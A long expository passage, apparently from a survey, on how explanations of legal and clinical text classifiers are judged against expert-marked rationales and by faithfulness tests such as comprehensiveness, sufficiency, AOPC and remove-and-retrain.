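Researchers who test whether heat maps are plausible use the term "gold rationales" for the passages that experts mark. In law, they can also write a program to collect "silver rationales", the facts a court refers to in its own reasoning. Both kinds rest on assumptions that are hard to check, although the names suggest that gold rationales are simply better. When two human rights lawyers independently marked the same cases, most of the words one lawyer marked were not marked by the other.

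### Gold and silver rationales

A judgment of the European Court of Human Rights sets out the facts in numbered paragraphs, then gives the Court's legal reasoning, which often refers back to them. In the custody case, the Court might write that the regional court gave the same reasons each time and add "see paragraphs 14 and 31 above". A program can find such references and label paragraphs 14 and 31 as the rationale. This costs almost nothing, even for thousands of cases, whereas experts are expensive. Namazov and colleagues describe an earlier dataset of the Court's cases in which experts supplied gold rationales for only 50 cases.

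Using silver rationales means assuming that a court's stated reasons are its actual reasons. Several judges deliberate in private and then publish a text that must justify the result to the parties and later courts. Two judges may vote for a violation on different grounds, and the text may give only the ground both could accept. Even if the judges are candid, their cross-references are a rough guide to relevance. A court may cite a paragraph only to establish a date or reject one side's argument, and it may discuss a decisive fact without giving its paragraph number.

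Researchers who use one expert's marks as gold rationales assume that the rest of the profession would mark the same passages. With only one set of marks, they cannot tell a model's error from a disagreement between lawyers.

Both kinds also depend on how the Court's registry staff write the facts section. They write it after the applicant and the government have exchanged arguments, and they leave out much of what the applicant originally alleged, so neither the expert nor the classifier sees that material. Because the section is part of a judgment, it may also give the most space to the facts that decided the case, which would make the relevant passages easier to find than in the original complaint.

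### Two lawyers, 76 complaints

Xu, Santosh and colleagues (2023), in *From Dissonance to Insights*, collected gold rationales from two lawyers instead of one. They named the dataset RAVE, for "Rationale Variation in ECHR" (European Convention on Human Rights). One lawyer had worked as a case lawyer at the European Court of Human Rights, and the other was a visiting law professor who had spent three months there as a trainee. Both co-wrote the paper and helped refine the annotation guidelines, so they knew the task unusually well.

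The team drew 50 cases from 2019 to 2022 and used ten for practice. The other 40 averaged 2,764 words and 40 paragraphs. Applicants often complain under several articles of the Convention, and a fact that matters for one article may be irrelevant to another. The lawyers therefore marked each case separately for each article, giving 76 case-article pairs. For each pair, they read the facts, predicted whether the Court had found a violation, and marked the text that supported their prediction. They did not see the Court's reasoning or decision.

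Xu and colleagues computed Cohen's kappa for each pair, word by word, treating very common words such as "the" as unmarked. The mean was 0.24, with a range of −0.03 to 0.56. Only 13 of the 76 pairs fell between 0.4 and 0.6, which researchers usually call moderate agreement. In three pairs, one lawyer marked passages while the other found nothing relevant in the case.

The first lawyer marked 485 words per pair on average and the second marked 373. In a case of average length, a kappa of 0.24 means that they marked about 153 of the same words, compared with about 65 if they had marked words at random. Scored against the first lawyer's marks, the second lawyer's would get an F1 score of 0.36. The difference in how many words they marked explains little of this disagreement. With the same averages, kappa would still be 0.85 if the first lawyer had also marked every word the second did.

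### Why they disagreed

Xu and colleagues sort the possible causes of disagreement into two groups. Some lie in the data:

- The law may allow more than one reading, since the drafters of the Convention kept it abstract on purpose.
- The facts may be repetitive or badly told.
- The annotators may lack information about what the applicant complained of.

Annotators may also disagree because they make careless mistakes, struggle with the software, or bring different training and opinions to the case. They may change their minds over time, and so may the courts whose case law they apply.

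To test some of these causes, Xu and colleagues chose a measurable sign of each and compared the lawyers' agreement with and without it. Missing information had the clearest effect. The Court's public database often lists only an applicant's main complaint and omits the subsidiary ones. Xu and colleagues found such omissions in about a quarter of their 50 cases and corrected them from the judgments. For the omitted complaints, the mean kappa was 0.09, compared with 0.28 for the rest. The lawyers explained that they read the facts differently depending on whether a complaint is main or subsidiary, and they had not been told which it was.

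Agreement was lower for complaints under Article 6, the right to a fair trial, than for those under other articles (mean kappa 0.15 versus 0.26). Article 6 contains several guarantees, including a hearing within a reasonable time and an impartial court. A lawyer who thinks the complaint is about delay will mark dates, while one who thinks it is about impartiality will mark what the judge did. Agreement also fell somewhat as the number of paragraphs rose (correlation −0.27).

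Two results were unexpected. Agreement was higher in cases where the judges had split (about 0.34) than where they had not (0.22). Xu and colleagues suggest that the law had settled by the time the lawyers read these cases, but the oldest cases were only about four years old, which leaves little time for that. They also report higher agreement where the two lawyers predicted different outcomes, perhaps because both picked the same facts and interpreted them differently. However, the paper defines this variable as 1 when the predictions were the same, which would reverse the finding. If the definition is right, lawyers who predicted the same outcome agreed more on the facts, which is the expected result.

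Xu and colleagues ran seven tests on 76 pairs, many from the same case, so the weaker results, including the one for Article 6, may be due to chance. The result for omitted complaints is much stronger, and it suggests that annotators might agree more if researchers told them exactly which part of an article the applicant relies on and how central the complaint is.

Better instructions would not remove all the disagreement. Under the RAVE guidelines, annotators mark a repeated fact only once, unless the repetition is legally decisive, in which case they mark every instance. The guidelines' example of a fact to mark once is prolonged detention in which the domestic courts keep repeating their initial reasons. But in the custody case, a lawyer could argue that the repetition is the violation, because it shows that the regional court never reconsidered the detention. One lawyer might mark a single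 extension and another all four, and both could defend their choice under the guidelines.

### How high could a model score?

Xu and colleagues then compared both lawyers' marks with explanations of six classifiers. All six use BERT, a language model, or versions of it trained on legal text. Three received the facts and a list of the articles the applicant relied on, and the other three also received the wording of the article in question. Xu and colleagues computed integrated gradients for each outcome, gave each word the highest score among the pieces BERT splits it into, and counted a word as marked if its score passed a threshold.

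The mean kappa between the models' explanations and the lawyers' marks was between 0.11 and 0.12 for the first lawyer and between 0.09 and 0.10 for the second. Adding the wording of the article raised the classifiers' F1 score for predicting the Court's decisions from about 0.66 to about 0.74, but barely changed the explanations' agreement with either lawyer.

A model could score higher than 0.24, the lawyers' agreement with each other. The table, calculated from the average lengths, gives the kappa of three hypothetical explanations with each lawyer when the lawyers have 153 words in common.

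| The explanation highlights | Kappa with first lawyer | Kappa with second lawyer |
|---|---|---|
| Exactly the second lawyer's words | 0.24 | 1.00 |
| Only the words both lawyers marked | 0.43 | 0.55 |
| Every word that either lawyer marked | 0.77 | 0.63 |

An explanation can agree with both lawyers much more than they agree with each other, but it cannot reach an agreement score of 1 with both, because they marked different words.

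However, nobody could reliably produce the explanations in the last two rows without first seeing both lawyers' marks. A classifier trained only on court outcomes has no information about which of two defensible selections a particular lawyer will make. A kappa of 0.24 is therefore a reasonable target, since a model that reached it would match one lawyer about as well as another lawyer does. Disagreement between experts is a good reason not to expect 0.9, but it does not explain why the six models scored around 0.1, less than half the target.

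The target also differs between cases. For the omitted complaints, an explanation with a kappa of 0.09 would do as well as a second lawyer, but this would mean little because the lawyers barely agreed with each other. The 13 pairs on which they agreed best would make a fairer test, though that is a small sample.

### How coders marked the evidence for diagnoses

Experts might disagree less in medicine, where the evidence for a billing code is often a single word. Cheng, Jafari and colleagues (2023) built *MDACE*, the dataset of marked evidence that Beckh and colleagues later analysed. They started from MIMIC-III, a database of anonymized critical care records from a Boston hospital. MIMIC-III lists each patient's billing codes but not the words that support them.

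Cheng and colleagues hired two teams of two professional coders each. For 302 admissions, one team coded the hospital stay and marked enough evidence in the record to justify each code. The other team did professional fee coding, which covers the bills for clinicians' own work. It marked all the evidence it could find, but this took so long that it finished only 52 of the 302 records. The first team's standard is closer to normal practice, since a working coder moves on to the next code after finding good evidence for one. On average, the first team marked 13 passages per record for 11 codes, or roughly one per code, and the second marked 107 passages for 31 codes, or more than three per code.

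Before the main work began, both coders in each team marked the same three records independently. Cheng and colleagues measured their agreement with Krippendorff's alpha, which has the same scale as kappa and allows several codes for one passage. Alpha was 0.53 for the team that marked enough evidence and 0.24 for the team that marked all of it. The coders then reviewed each other's marks and discussed the differences, and a supervisor settled any that remained. Alpha then rose to 0.97 for the first team and 0.96 for the second.

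*Code Like Humans* (2025), which presents a coding system built from several language models, describes the quality of MDACE using the figures from after review. Those figures show that coders can settle their differences by talking, but not how closely a coder working alone would match the reference. An explanation method also works without discussion, so the initial figures of 0.53 and 0.24 are the better comparison, though they rest on only three records per team.

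The second team's 0.24 equals the lawyers' mean kappa, but the causes were different. The lawyers did not know, or did not agree on, what would count as relevant, whereas Cheng and colleagues found that coders had often marked equally good evidence in different places. For example, one coder assigned the code for cardiac arrest because of the word "asystole" in the discharge summary, while the other relied on "cardiac arrest" in a physician's note, and both were right. Coders also differed on whether to add codes for symptoms and external causes, which are not essential for billing. In the second team, one coder lacked experience and chose a wrong code for a nerve injury.

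The first team confirmed only 45% of the codes the hospital had originally assigned. Some of the evidence was missing, because more than a third of the records lacked operation reports. Cheng and colleagues think changes in the coding rules probably also contributed. Researchers train classifiers on the hospital's codes, and if a note does not support a code, no explanation method can highlight good evidence for it.

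### "Enough" and "all" as different targets

In MDACE, the first team was meant to mark enough evidence to justify each code, and the second was meant to mark all the evidence for it. The first team's evidence should therefore be a subset of the second's, and Beckh and colleagues checked whether it was. The teams had only 118 individual notes in common, in which they made 331 identical code assignments. The first team's evidence was a subset of the second's for only 55 of these assignments (17%).

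Some of the mismatch may come from small differences in marking. Cheng and colleagues noticed that coders sometimes marked only "effusions" where the full evidence was "bilateral pleural effusions", and the software did not let them link separate words. If the first team marked even one word that the second did not, its evidence was not a subset of the second team's. Beckh and colleagues also counted strict subsets, which normally excludes cases where both teams marked exactly the same words, so the teams may have agreed more than 17% of the time. Even so, the second team clearly did not just extend the first team's marks.

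The same explanation can score well under one standard and poorly under the other. Suppose a note mentions "hypertension" four times. A coder looking for just enough evidence marks only the first mention, while a coder looking for all the evidence marks all four. The table shows the F1 scores of three possible explanations.

| The explanation highlights | F1 against "enough" | F1 against "all" |
|---|---|---|
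| All four mentions | 0.40 | 1.00 |
| The first mention only | 1.00 | 0.40 |
| The third mention only | 0 | 0.40 |

The third explanation gets 0 against "enough" even though it points to good evidence. A greedy method that adds words until the model makes its prediction will usually stop after one mention, so it fits "enough" better, provided it picks the same mention as the coder. Integrated gradients tends to divide the score among all the mentions, which fits "all". A ranking of explanation methods against one team's marks therefore depends partly on which standard each method fits.

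To reduce the problem, Cheng and colleagues also score explanations ignoring position, so any mention of "hypertension" matches any other. This raises the third explanation's score against "enough" from 0 to 1. It does not help an explanation that highlights "HTN", and it can create false matches, because "hr" may mean "heart rate" in one line and "hour" in the next.

Legal annotation has the same ambiguity, and the RAVE rule on repeated facts in effect combines the two standards. Annotators need to mark only one mention of a repeated fact, unless the repetition is decisive, in which case they must mark every mention. An explanation method isn't given this rule, so it may lose points for highlighting the second and third mention of a fact that both lawyers consider important.

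### Choices that change the level of agreement

Researchers can design the task to raise agreement, but the marks then often mean something slightly different. For example, they can show the experts the whole judgment, including the court's reasoning. *Towards Explainability and Fairness in Swiss Judgement Prediction* (Santosh, Baumgartner and colleagues, 2024) did this partly so that lawyers who already knew a case would have no advantage. The three annotators' first marks on the German-language cases overlapped heavily, with most scores between 0.6 and 0.9, but these scores do not correct for chance, so they cannot be compared with kappa. Experts who have read the reasoning will also tend to mark what the court relied on. The gold rationale then depends on the court's stated reasons, which is the main weakness of a silver rationale.

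Researchers can instead reveal the outcome but not the reasoning. In Namazov and colleagues' experiment, the expert who selected passages knew which article was at issue and that the Court had found a violation of it. This removes any disagreement caused by experts predicting different outcomes. But an expert who would have decided the case differently must then find support for an outcome they think is wrong. Xu and colleagues withheld the outcome for this reason.

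The size of the marked unit affects measured agreement at least as much. If two lawyers each mark a different sentence in paragraph 14, they agree completely at paragraph level and not at all at word level. Xu and colleagues warn that comparing whole paragraphs may overestimate how well models match experts. Comparing single words may underestimate it, because differences no lawyer would care about count as disagreement, such as whether a mark includes the date at the start of a sentence.

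MDACE and the Swiss dataset merge their annotators' answers into one after discussion. This simplifies scoring and corrects plain mistakes such as the wrong nerve code, but nobody can later distinguish a passage that everyone marked from one that a supervisor decided on. Xu and colleagues kept the two lawyers' marks separate and reported each model's agreement with each lawyer. With five or ten annotators, researchers could also weight each word by the number of people who marked it, so that missing a passage everyone chose would lower a method's score more than missing a disputed one.

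Experts can also rate an explanation directly, instead of marking passages to compare it with. Kim, Deng and colleagues (2022), in *Can Current Explainability Help Provide References in Clinical Notes to Support Humans*, showed snippets from clinical notes to six professional coders and two people without coding experience, who rated each snippet as highly informative, informative or irrelevant to a code. This method lets a coder who would have marked "asystole" accept "cardiac arrest" as well. But someone who sees only a snippet can't notice better evidence elsewhere in the note.

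In 2026, Namazov and colleagues had a second expert rate passages selected from legal cases. The expert saw only those passages and decided whether, together, they supported finding a violation and were sufficient to establish one. Four legal experts repeatedly revised the guidelines while working through twelve pilot decisions, partly to agree on what it means for a passage to "support" a conclusion. Rating passages this way avoids the problem of equally good passages, but the final ratings covered ten cases and depend on one lawyer's opinion.

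## How is faithfulness measured when the model's reasons are unknown?

Lawyers and medical coders can mark the passages they would cite, but they cannot see which passages a classifier used. Researchers therefore test faithfulness by experimenting on the classifier itself. They delete the passages that an explanation ranks highest, or delete everything else, and record how the prediction changes. If the classifier relied on those passages, the first edit should change its prediction a lot and the second very little. These tests need no annotators, so researchers can run them on thousands of documents. Their main weakness is that a document full of blanks is unlike anything in the classifier's training data. Some of the tests' scores also depend on things other than faithfulness.

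### Keeping the rationale and removing it

DeYoung, Jain and colleagues (2019), in *ERASER*, defined the two measures that most later papers use. ERASER is a benchmark of seven English datasets with rationales that people marked, including one built from reports of medical trials. Let p be the probability that the classifier gives to the category it predicted for the full document. Then

comprehensiveness = p(full text) − p(text without the rationale)

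sufficiency = p(full text) − p(rationale alone)

A good rationale scores high on comprehensiveness but, despite the name, low on sufficiency, because the probability should barely fall when the classifier receives only the rationale. DeYoung and colleagues call the best way to measure faithfulness "an open question" and offer these measures as a starting point.

Suppose a classifier gives a violation a probability of 0.90 on the full facts of a case, 0.80 on the rationale alone and 0.60 on the text without the rationale. Comprehensiveness is then 0.30 (0.90 − 0.60) and sufficiency is 0.10 (0.90 − 0.80). Whether 0.30 is a large drop depends on the probability the classifier gives for an empty text. If that is also 0.60, removing the rationale lowers the probability as much as removing the whole text.

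Carton, Rathore and Tan (2020), in *Evaluating and Characterizing Human Rationales*, therefore divide by the "null difference", the gap between the full text and the empty one. If the classifier outputs 0.40 for an empty text, the gap is 0.50, and

normalized sufficiency = (0.80 − 0.40) / (0.90 − 0.40) = 0.8

normalized comprehensiveness = (0.90 − 0.60) / (0.90 − 0.40) = 0.6

Higher scores are now better for both. In *Flexible Instance-Specific Rationalization of NLP Models*, Chrysostomou and Aletras (2021) compute these scores for the label the model predicted, even when it is wrong. Namazov and colleagues use a version that also sets negative differences to zero, so the score is capped at 1 when a rationale makes the model more confident than the full text does.

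In a dataset of personal attacks among Wikipedia editors, very short or even empty rationales for "no attack" had seemed highly sufficient. After normalizing the scores, Carton and colleagues found that these rationales were barely more informative than an empty text. The same thing would happen with a hospital note that does not support a code. The classifier would predict "no code" from either the note or a blank page, so the null difference is close to zero and the normalized scores become unstable or undefined. These measures work much better for evaluating explanations of why a code applies than of why it does not.

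Sufficiency and comprehensiveness can differ sharply. If a model assigns the code for hypertension when a note contains either "hypertension" or "HTN", and a note contains both, the rationale "hypertension" has a normalized sufficiency of 1 and a normalized comprehensiveness of 0. For the model that needs both "diabetes" and "neuropathy", the rationale "diabetes" scores 0 on sufficiency and 1 on comprehensiveness. In the violation example, the rationale raises the model's output by 0.40 when added to an empty text but by only 0.30 when added to the rest of the document, which suggests that the rest contains some of the same evidence.

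### Deletion curves

Most explanation methods score every token but don't specify which tokens make up the rationale. DeYoung and colleagues therefore delete the top 1%, 5%, 10%, 20% and 50% of tokens in turn and average the falls in probability. Other researchers delete one token at a time until none remain. Plotting the probability against the share of deleted tokens gives a deletion curve. The average fall corresponds to the area over this curve, usually abbreviated AOPC, for "area over the perturbation curve". A method that ranks the decisive words first produces a steep early drop and so a large area.

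The cut-offs matter a great deal in clinical text, where the evidence for a code is often only two tokens long. The top 1% of a 2,000-token note is 20 tokens, so a method that ranks the two decisive tokens 19th and 20th scores as well as one that ranks them first and second. Deleting one token at a time hardly helps, because if only those two tokens affect the prediction, the weaker ranking still gets at least 99% of the maximum area. For notes like these, a researcher would need cut-offs of one, two or five tokens.

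### Remove and retrain

*A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks* (Hooker, Erhan and colleagues, 2018) uses remove and retrain (ROAR) to avoid testing a model on damaged inputs unlike those it saw in training. Applied to text, ROAR removes the highest-ranked tokens from every training and test document, then trains a new model on what remains. If accuracy drops, the removed tokens carried information that the new model could not find elsewhere. Hooker and colleagues repeat the training five times for each method and level of removal, so comparing eight methods at five levels would take 200 training runs.

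If accuracy does not drop after retraining, the explanation may be bad or the evidence may be redundant. Hooker and colleagues note that when features are completely redundant, accuracy may not drop until all of them are removed. For example, a model retrained on notes without "hypertension" learns to use "HTN" instead.

ROAR also doesn't test the original classifier, which is what someone auditing a classifier already in use needs to test. *GANMEX* (2020), a paper on explaining image classifiers, points out that AOPC tests one particular model, while ROAR tests a series of retrained models and so indicates whether a method finds the key features of the dataset. Suppose the custody classifier relies on the name of a regional court, and a faithful explanation ranks that name first. Once the name is removed from every document, a retrained model may learn to use the length of detention and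 predict just as well. ROAR would then give a low score to the explanation that correctly identified the original classifier's shortcut.

### Early comparisons with different winners

DeYoung and colleagues compared LIME, simple gradients and attention weights with random scores. LIME did best on most of the datasets. On a dataset for checking claims against source texts, LIME's comprehensiveness was 0.212, against 0.059 for gradients, 0.037 for attention and 0.034 for random scores. On the medical trial reports, however, attention matched the evidence marked by people far better than the other methods, but deleting its top tokens left the prediction essentially unchanged (comprehensiveness −0.002). Attention was therefore plausible there but not faithful, at least on this measure, although the model itself predicted the trial results poorly.

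Atanasova and colleagues ran a broader comparison in 2020, with three kinds of network and three datasets: movie reviews, tweets and pairs of sentences. They masked tokens in steps of 10%, up to 100%, and measured how the model's performance fell. Gradient-based methods were the most faithful on this test. On an average of faithfulness and four other properties, such as agreement with people's rationales and similar explanations for similar inputs, a gradient-based method came first or second in all nine combinations of network and dataset. LIME came first in two, and occlusion did worst overall.

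This is weaker support for gradients than it sounds. The average mixes faithfulness with plausibility, and it is hard to read as a measure of quality because random scores got 0.517 and occlusion got 0.323 on movie reviews with a transformer, the type of network behind BERT. The result also depended on how the researchers combined the gradient values for each token. On sentence pairs, Input×Gradient scored 0.796 with the L2 norm and 0.364 with a simple mean. The comparison did not include integrated gradients.

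Hase, Xie and Bansal (2021), in *The Out-of-Distribution Problem in Explainability and Search Methods for Feature Importance Explanations*, found the opposite order. They tested BERT models on six datasets and allowed each method about 1,000 runs of the model. LIME beat integrated gradients on both sufficiency and comprehensiveness in every comparison in their main results. However, they summed each token's gradient values, which ranks tokens exactly as the mean does, and the mean had performed badly for Atanasova and colleagues. This may explain some of the reversal. These papers do not identify a generally best method that a hospital or court could adopt without testing it on its own model.

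### Lost evidence or strange input?

When a researcher masks a rationale and the probability falls from 0.90 to 0.60, the classifier may have lost evidence, or the blanks themselves may have affected its output. Critics usually complain that the test cannot separate the two. Hase and colleagues think this complaint is not quite right, because for a given trained model, masking the words clearly caused the prediction to change. They object instead to how people interpret the result. People expect an importance score to reflect what the model learned from its data, but on inputs unlike that data, the output partly reflects accidents of training.

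They give the example of a model trained to label single words as positive or negative. Masking the word leaves only a mask token. No training example looked like that, so the model's output for it depends largely on its random starting weights and the developer's settings. The importance of the word "awful" is then the difference between a learned output and an arbitrary one. Retraining the model from a different random start could change that importance.

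Some ways of removing words reduce a model's accuracy less than others. Hase and colleagues removed random tokens in five ways and measured how much accuracy the models lost. Accuracy fell least when they substituted mask tokens or hid the removed tokens from the network's attention. Replacing embeddings with zeros, the usual baseline for integrated gradients on text, lowered accuracy by up to 10.45 points more than mask tokens did. Averaging the predictions over likely replacement words is close to the theoretical form of SHAP, but it regularly left accuracy more than 10 points lower than the best option did.

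A developer could also exploit the problem on purpose. Hsia, Pruthi and colleagues (2023), in *Goodhart's Law Applies to NLP's Explanation Benchmarks*, greatly raised a model's comprehensiveness and sufficiency scores without changing its predictions or explanations on ordinary test documents. This was possible because a short rationale, a document with the rationale cut out and an ordinary document look very different, so a model can stay confident on the isolated rationale and lose confidence on the text with gaps. A company that had to report these scores to a regulator could raise them without improving its explanations.

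If a model was not built to fool the test, masking the same number of random tokens is a useful control. If masking the rationale lowers the probability by 0.30 and masking random tokens lowers it by 0.28, the rationale accounts for very little of the fall. DeYoung and colleagues report scores for random tokens for this reason. On sentence pairs, keeping only the tokens with the highest attention lowered the probability by 0.583 on average, while keeping random tokens lowered it by only 0.487.

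### Comparing one model with another

Developers often compare the AOPC scores of a new model and an old one to see whether the new one is easier to explain. Edin, Motzfeldt and colleagues (2024) argue in *Normalized AOPC* that this comparison is invalid, and they found eleven studies at leading venues that made it. They illustrate their argument with four tiny models, each of which has four inputs, all equal to 1, and outputs 1. The table gives each model's highest and lowest possible AOPC across all rankings of the inputs.

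| Model's output | Highest AOPC | Lowest AOPC |
|---|---|---|
| 0.2a + 0.3b + 0.1c + 0.4d | 0.75 | 0.50 |
| 0.1b + 0.7c + 0.2d | 0.90 | 0.35 |
| 0.7 if a or b, plus 0.3 if c or d | 0.60 | 0.325 |
| 0.7 if a and b, plus 0.3 if c and d | 0.925 | 0.65 |

For the model in the top row, the true attributions are the weights. Deleting the inputs from largest weight to smallest lowers the output by a total of 0.4, then 0.7, 0.9 and 1.0, which averages 0.75. Perfect attributions for the model in the second row score 0.90, because that model relies mostly on one input. The model in the third row has the same redundancy as "hypertension" and "HTN", and no explanation of it can score above 0.60. An explanation of the model in the last row scores at least 0.65 even if it ranks the inputs as badly as possible.

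Real models differ too. On short restaurant and shop reviews, the average upper limit was about 0.3 for one model and 0.8 for another, so a score of 0.25 would be nearly perfect for one and poor for the other. Edin and colleagues rescale each score by the limits for that model and document:

normalized AOPC = (AOPC − lowest) / (highest − lowest)

Both linear models then score 1 with their true attributions. Across five datasets, rescaling often changed which models seemed to have the most faithful explanations. On news articles, the raw and rescaled comprehensiveness rankings of models correlated at only 0.25, where 1 would mean the same order. The ranking of explanation methods for a given model changed much less, with correlations between 0.81 and 0.99. Raw AOPC is therefore usually good enough for choosing an explanation method for a single model.

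Finding the limits exactly means trying every order of the tokens. Edin and colleagues use an approximate search instead. It takes about ten minutes for a 512-token text on an A100 processor. The number of model runs grows with the square of the text's length, so a 4,300-token Strasbourg case would take roughly twelve hours, or more if each run also took longer. Carton and colleagues' normalization needs only one extra run, on an empty text, but it doesn't correct for the redundancy in the third model.

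Other tests check whether attribution scores add up to the right change in output. Sensitivity-n, for example, deletes n tokens and compares the fall in output with the sum of their scores. These tests also fail when words are redundant. If a model outputs 1 when a text contains "hypertension" or "HTN" and 0 otherwise, and a text contains both, deleting either word alone changes nothing, so each score must be 0. But deleting both lowers the output by 1, so the scores must also add up to 1, which is impossible if both are 0.

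### Methods that compute their own test score

The comprehensiveness of a one-word rationale is the full prediction minus the prediction without that word, which is also the word's occlusion score. If the test allows one word, no method can score higher than occlusion, provided occlusion removes words in the same way as the test. LIME matches the measure less closely, but it also uses predictions on masked copies of the text. Gradient-based methods don't use those predictions, so the test puts them at a disadvantage that may be unrelated to faithfulness.

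A program can also search for the rationale with the best score. *The Solvability of Interpretability Evaluation Metrics* (Zhou and Shah, 2022) shows that such a search exists for every evaluation metric of this kind, so each metric can be used to generate explanations. One of the two methods that Namazov and colleagues ran on human rights cases learns a mask meant to be sufficient, comprehensive and short, and, as expected, it scored highest on both normalized measures. Hase and colleagues used a very simple search that draws random sets of tokens, scores each one and keeps the best. It beat LIME on sufficiency in nine of ten comparisons.

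Zhou and Shah argue that if comprehensiveness measures faithfulness, the rationale with the highest comprehensiveness is the most faithful one, so there is no reason to settle for LIME. The argument is sound only if the measure is right. A search through thousands of masked texts will also find odd combinations of words that happen to push the output of a model unprepared for masked text close to 0 or 1. Fragments like "stated that, based", which a legal expert rejected, may have scored well for this reason. When a method optimizes the score, a high score is weak evidence that the model relied on the selected words when it processed the full document.

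A rationale's length also affects its scores. An explanation that highlights the whole document gets a perfect 1 on both normalized measures, because the rationale is the full text and removing it leaves nothing. Scores are therefore comparable only between rationales of similar length. DeYoung and colleagues either fix the length at the average for human rationales or use the same set of percentages of the text for every method. Methods that choose their own length need a further check, such as a comparison with random passages of equal length.

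### When methods disagree

Practitioners who can't measure faithfulness directly often run several explanation methods and check whether they agree. Krishna, Han and colleagues (2022), in *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning*, interviewed 25 data scientists who use explanations at work. Of these, 22 regularly ran more than one method on the same prediction, and 21 had seen the methods disagree. They cared whether the methods agreed on which features ranked highest, in what order, and whether each counted for or against the prediction. They did not mind differences in the numbers themselves, since LIME and SHAP use different scales.

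Krishna and colleagues then compared six methods on a classifier of news sentences, using each method's top 11 words, about a quarter of an average sentence. For most pairs of methods, fewer than 10% of those words appeared in the same position in both lists. Requiring the same position is strict, since random lists would match in about 2% of positions. Regardless of position, plain gradients and Input×Gradient shared 61% of their top words, compared with 25% expected by chance. The gradient-based methods ranked words more like each other than like LIME or Kernel SHAP. Disagreement was worse for text than for tables with a few columns, so it may be worse still for court judgments of several thousand words.

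In a follow-up study, Krishna and colleagues showed participants pairs of conflicting explanations and asked which they would rely on. In 86% of responses, people used an arbitrary rule, such as picking a favourite method, or did not know what to do. The reasons given to a litigant for a prediction could therefore depend on which explanation method the developer prefers.

Methods can disagree without any of them being wrong, as the scores of 0 and 0.5 for "hypertension" illustrate. Similar methods can also agree because they make the same mistake. *Reckoning with the Disagreement Problem* (2023) proposes training the model so that explanation methods agree more, with the developer controlling how much they disagree. This would spare users a confusing choice and may produce simpler models that are easier to explain. But agreement that the developer had trained for would no longer be independent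 evidence that the methods are right. Researchers can get such evidence by planting the answer in the training data.

### Preparing the model for the test

Developers can train models on masked text if the problem is that the models have never seen it. Hase and colleagues added a masked copy of every document to the training data, with the same label and 5% to 50% of the tokens left. This lowered accuracy on ordinary text by 0.7 points on average and raised accuracy on masked text by up to 22.9 points. After this training, the choice between mask tokens, zeros and deletion made almost no difference.

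Scores on the faithfulness measures often got worse. On a set of yes-or-no questions about Wikipedia passages, the best comprehensiveness score random search found fell from 56 points to 32. Hase and colleagues conclude that the earlier scores were inflated, because it is easier to find words whose removal disrupts the predictions of a model that was never trained on text with gaps. They warn against preferring an ordinary model because it looks easier to explain. They add that the extra training may not remove every effect of the random starting weights.

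In 2026, Madsen and colleagues defined faithfulness relative to a stated set of edits and a stated tolerance. Under their definition, the explanation's scores must predict how the output changes under each edit, to within the tolerance (agreement), and the model's training must have covered edits of that kind (validity).

In the earlier example with two mentions of high blood pressure, scores of 0.5 each predict that deleting one mention lowers the output by 0.5. The output does not change, so agreement fails at a tolerance of 0.1. The scores correctly predict that deleting both mentions lowers the output by 1. Occlusion's scores of 0 pass for single deletions and fail for the double deletion. The definition specifies which edits the scores should predict the effects of, and a heat map does not.

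Standard methods on ordinary classifiers are not guaranteed to meet both conditions. Gradients measure the effect of a tiny change, which predicts the effect of deleting a word only if the model is close to linear between the original input and the input without that word. Perturbation methods measure deletions directly, but usually on kinds of input that the model never trained on. The language model that Madsen and colleagues trained on masked text meets the validity condition for masking.

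The definition would rule out most explanations of classifiers already in use in law and medicine, including some accurate ones. Validity also has limits, because a model trained on randomly scattered blanks may still respond oddly when a lawyer removes paragraphs 14 to 31 together. A developer who wants valid tests therefore has to anticipate, before training, which deletions people will ask about.

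## How closely do explanations match legal experts on human rights cases?

Researchers have compared explanations with legal reasoning most often on cases from the European Court of Human Rights, and the match has been poor. They use these cases largely because the Court publishes its judgments in an online database, HUDOC, and each judgment sets out the facts in numbered paragraphs and records, article by article, whether the state breached the Convention. A program can therefore label thousands of cases without a lawyer's help, and models and lawyers can choose from the same numbered paragraphs. Brandl, Bugliarello and Chalkidis (2023), in *On the Interplay between Fairness and Explainability*, also used these cases to study whether fairer models rely on more plausible explanations, and found fairness and plausibility largely unrelated.

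### A model that selects its own paragraphs

Chalkidis, Fergadiotis and colleagues (2021), in *Paragraph-level Rationale Extraction through Regularization*, released the first dataset of rationales for legal text. It contains 11,000 cases from the European Court of Human Rights, with silver rationales that a program collected from the Court's references to its own fact paragraphs. For 50 of the test cases, a lawyer with experience of the Court also marked the relevant paragraphs. These 50 cases concerned only the right to life, the ban on torture, the right to liberty and the right to a fair trial, where the result depends more on the facts than under other articles.

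The classifier predicts which articles the applicant invoked. This is easier than predicting the judgment, because a paragraph about a beating by police suggests a complaint of torture whether or not the Court believed the applicant. The classifier scores every paragraph between 0 and 1, discards those that score 0.5 or less, and predicts from the rest, which form the rationale. Training penalizes it for keeping much more or less than 30% of the paragraphs and, in the best version, for making a selection that doesn't clearly outperform a random one. The rationale is thus a step in the prediction, whereas gradient-based and perturbation-based methods explain an existing model.

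Chalkidis and colleagues compared the model's selections with the lawyer's using R-precision. If the lawyer marked eight paragraphs in a case, R-precision is the share of the model's top eight that the lawyer also marked. The best model averaged 53.6%. Random selections averaged 35.1%, because the lawyer marked 36% of the paragraphs in an average case. The best model therefore closed about 29% of the gap between chance and perfect agreement. Yet it predicted the invoked articles almost as well as the lawyer did from the same facts, with an F1 score of 0.88 against 0.92.

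Some of the model's choices were plainly wrong. It treated mentions of medical examinations as support for a torture complaint, and appeals to higher courts as support for a complaint about detention, even without concrete evidence of either. Other differences are less clearly mistakes. In *Knežević v. Croatia*, a test case that closely resembles the custody example, courts in Split kept extending a suspect's detention before trial. The model selected a paragraph that reports several extensions on the same grounds, but skipped an earlier one in which an investigating judge also repeated his reasons. The lawyer who marked the cases observed that part of a full rationale can be enough to justify a complaint, so an incomplete selection may still be convincing.

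A built-in rationale may also be an incomplete account of how the model reaches its prediction. When Chalkidis and colleagues gave the model only the paragraphs it had not selected, it reached an F1 of 0.56, compared with 0.73 on the full text and 0.31 for random guessing. The network also mixes information between paragraphs before selecting any, so its representation of a selected paragraph can include information from one it discards.

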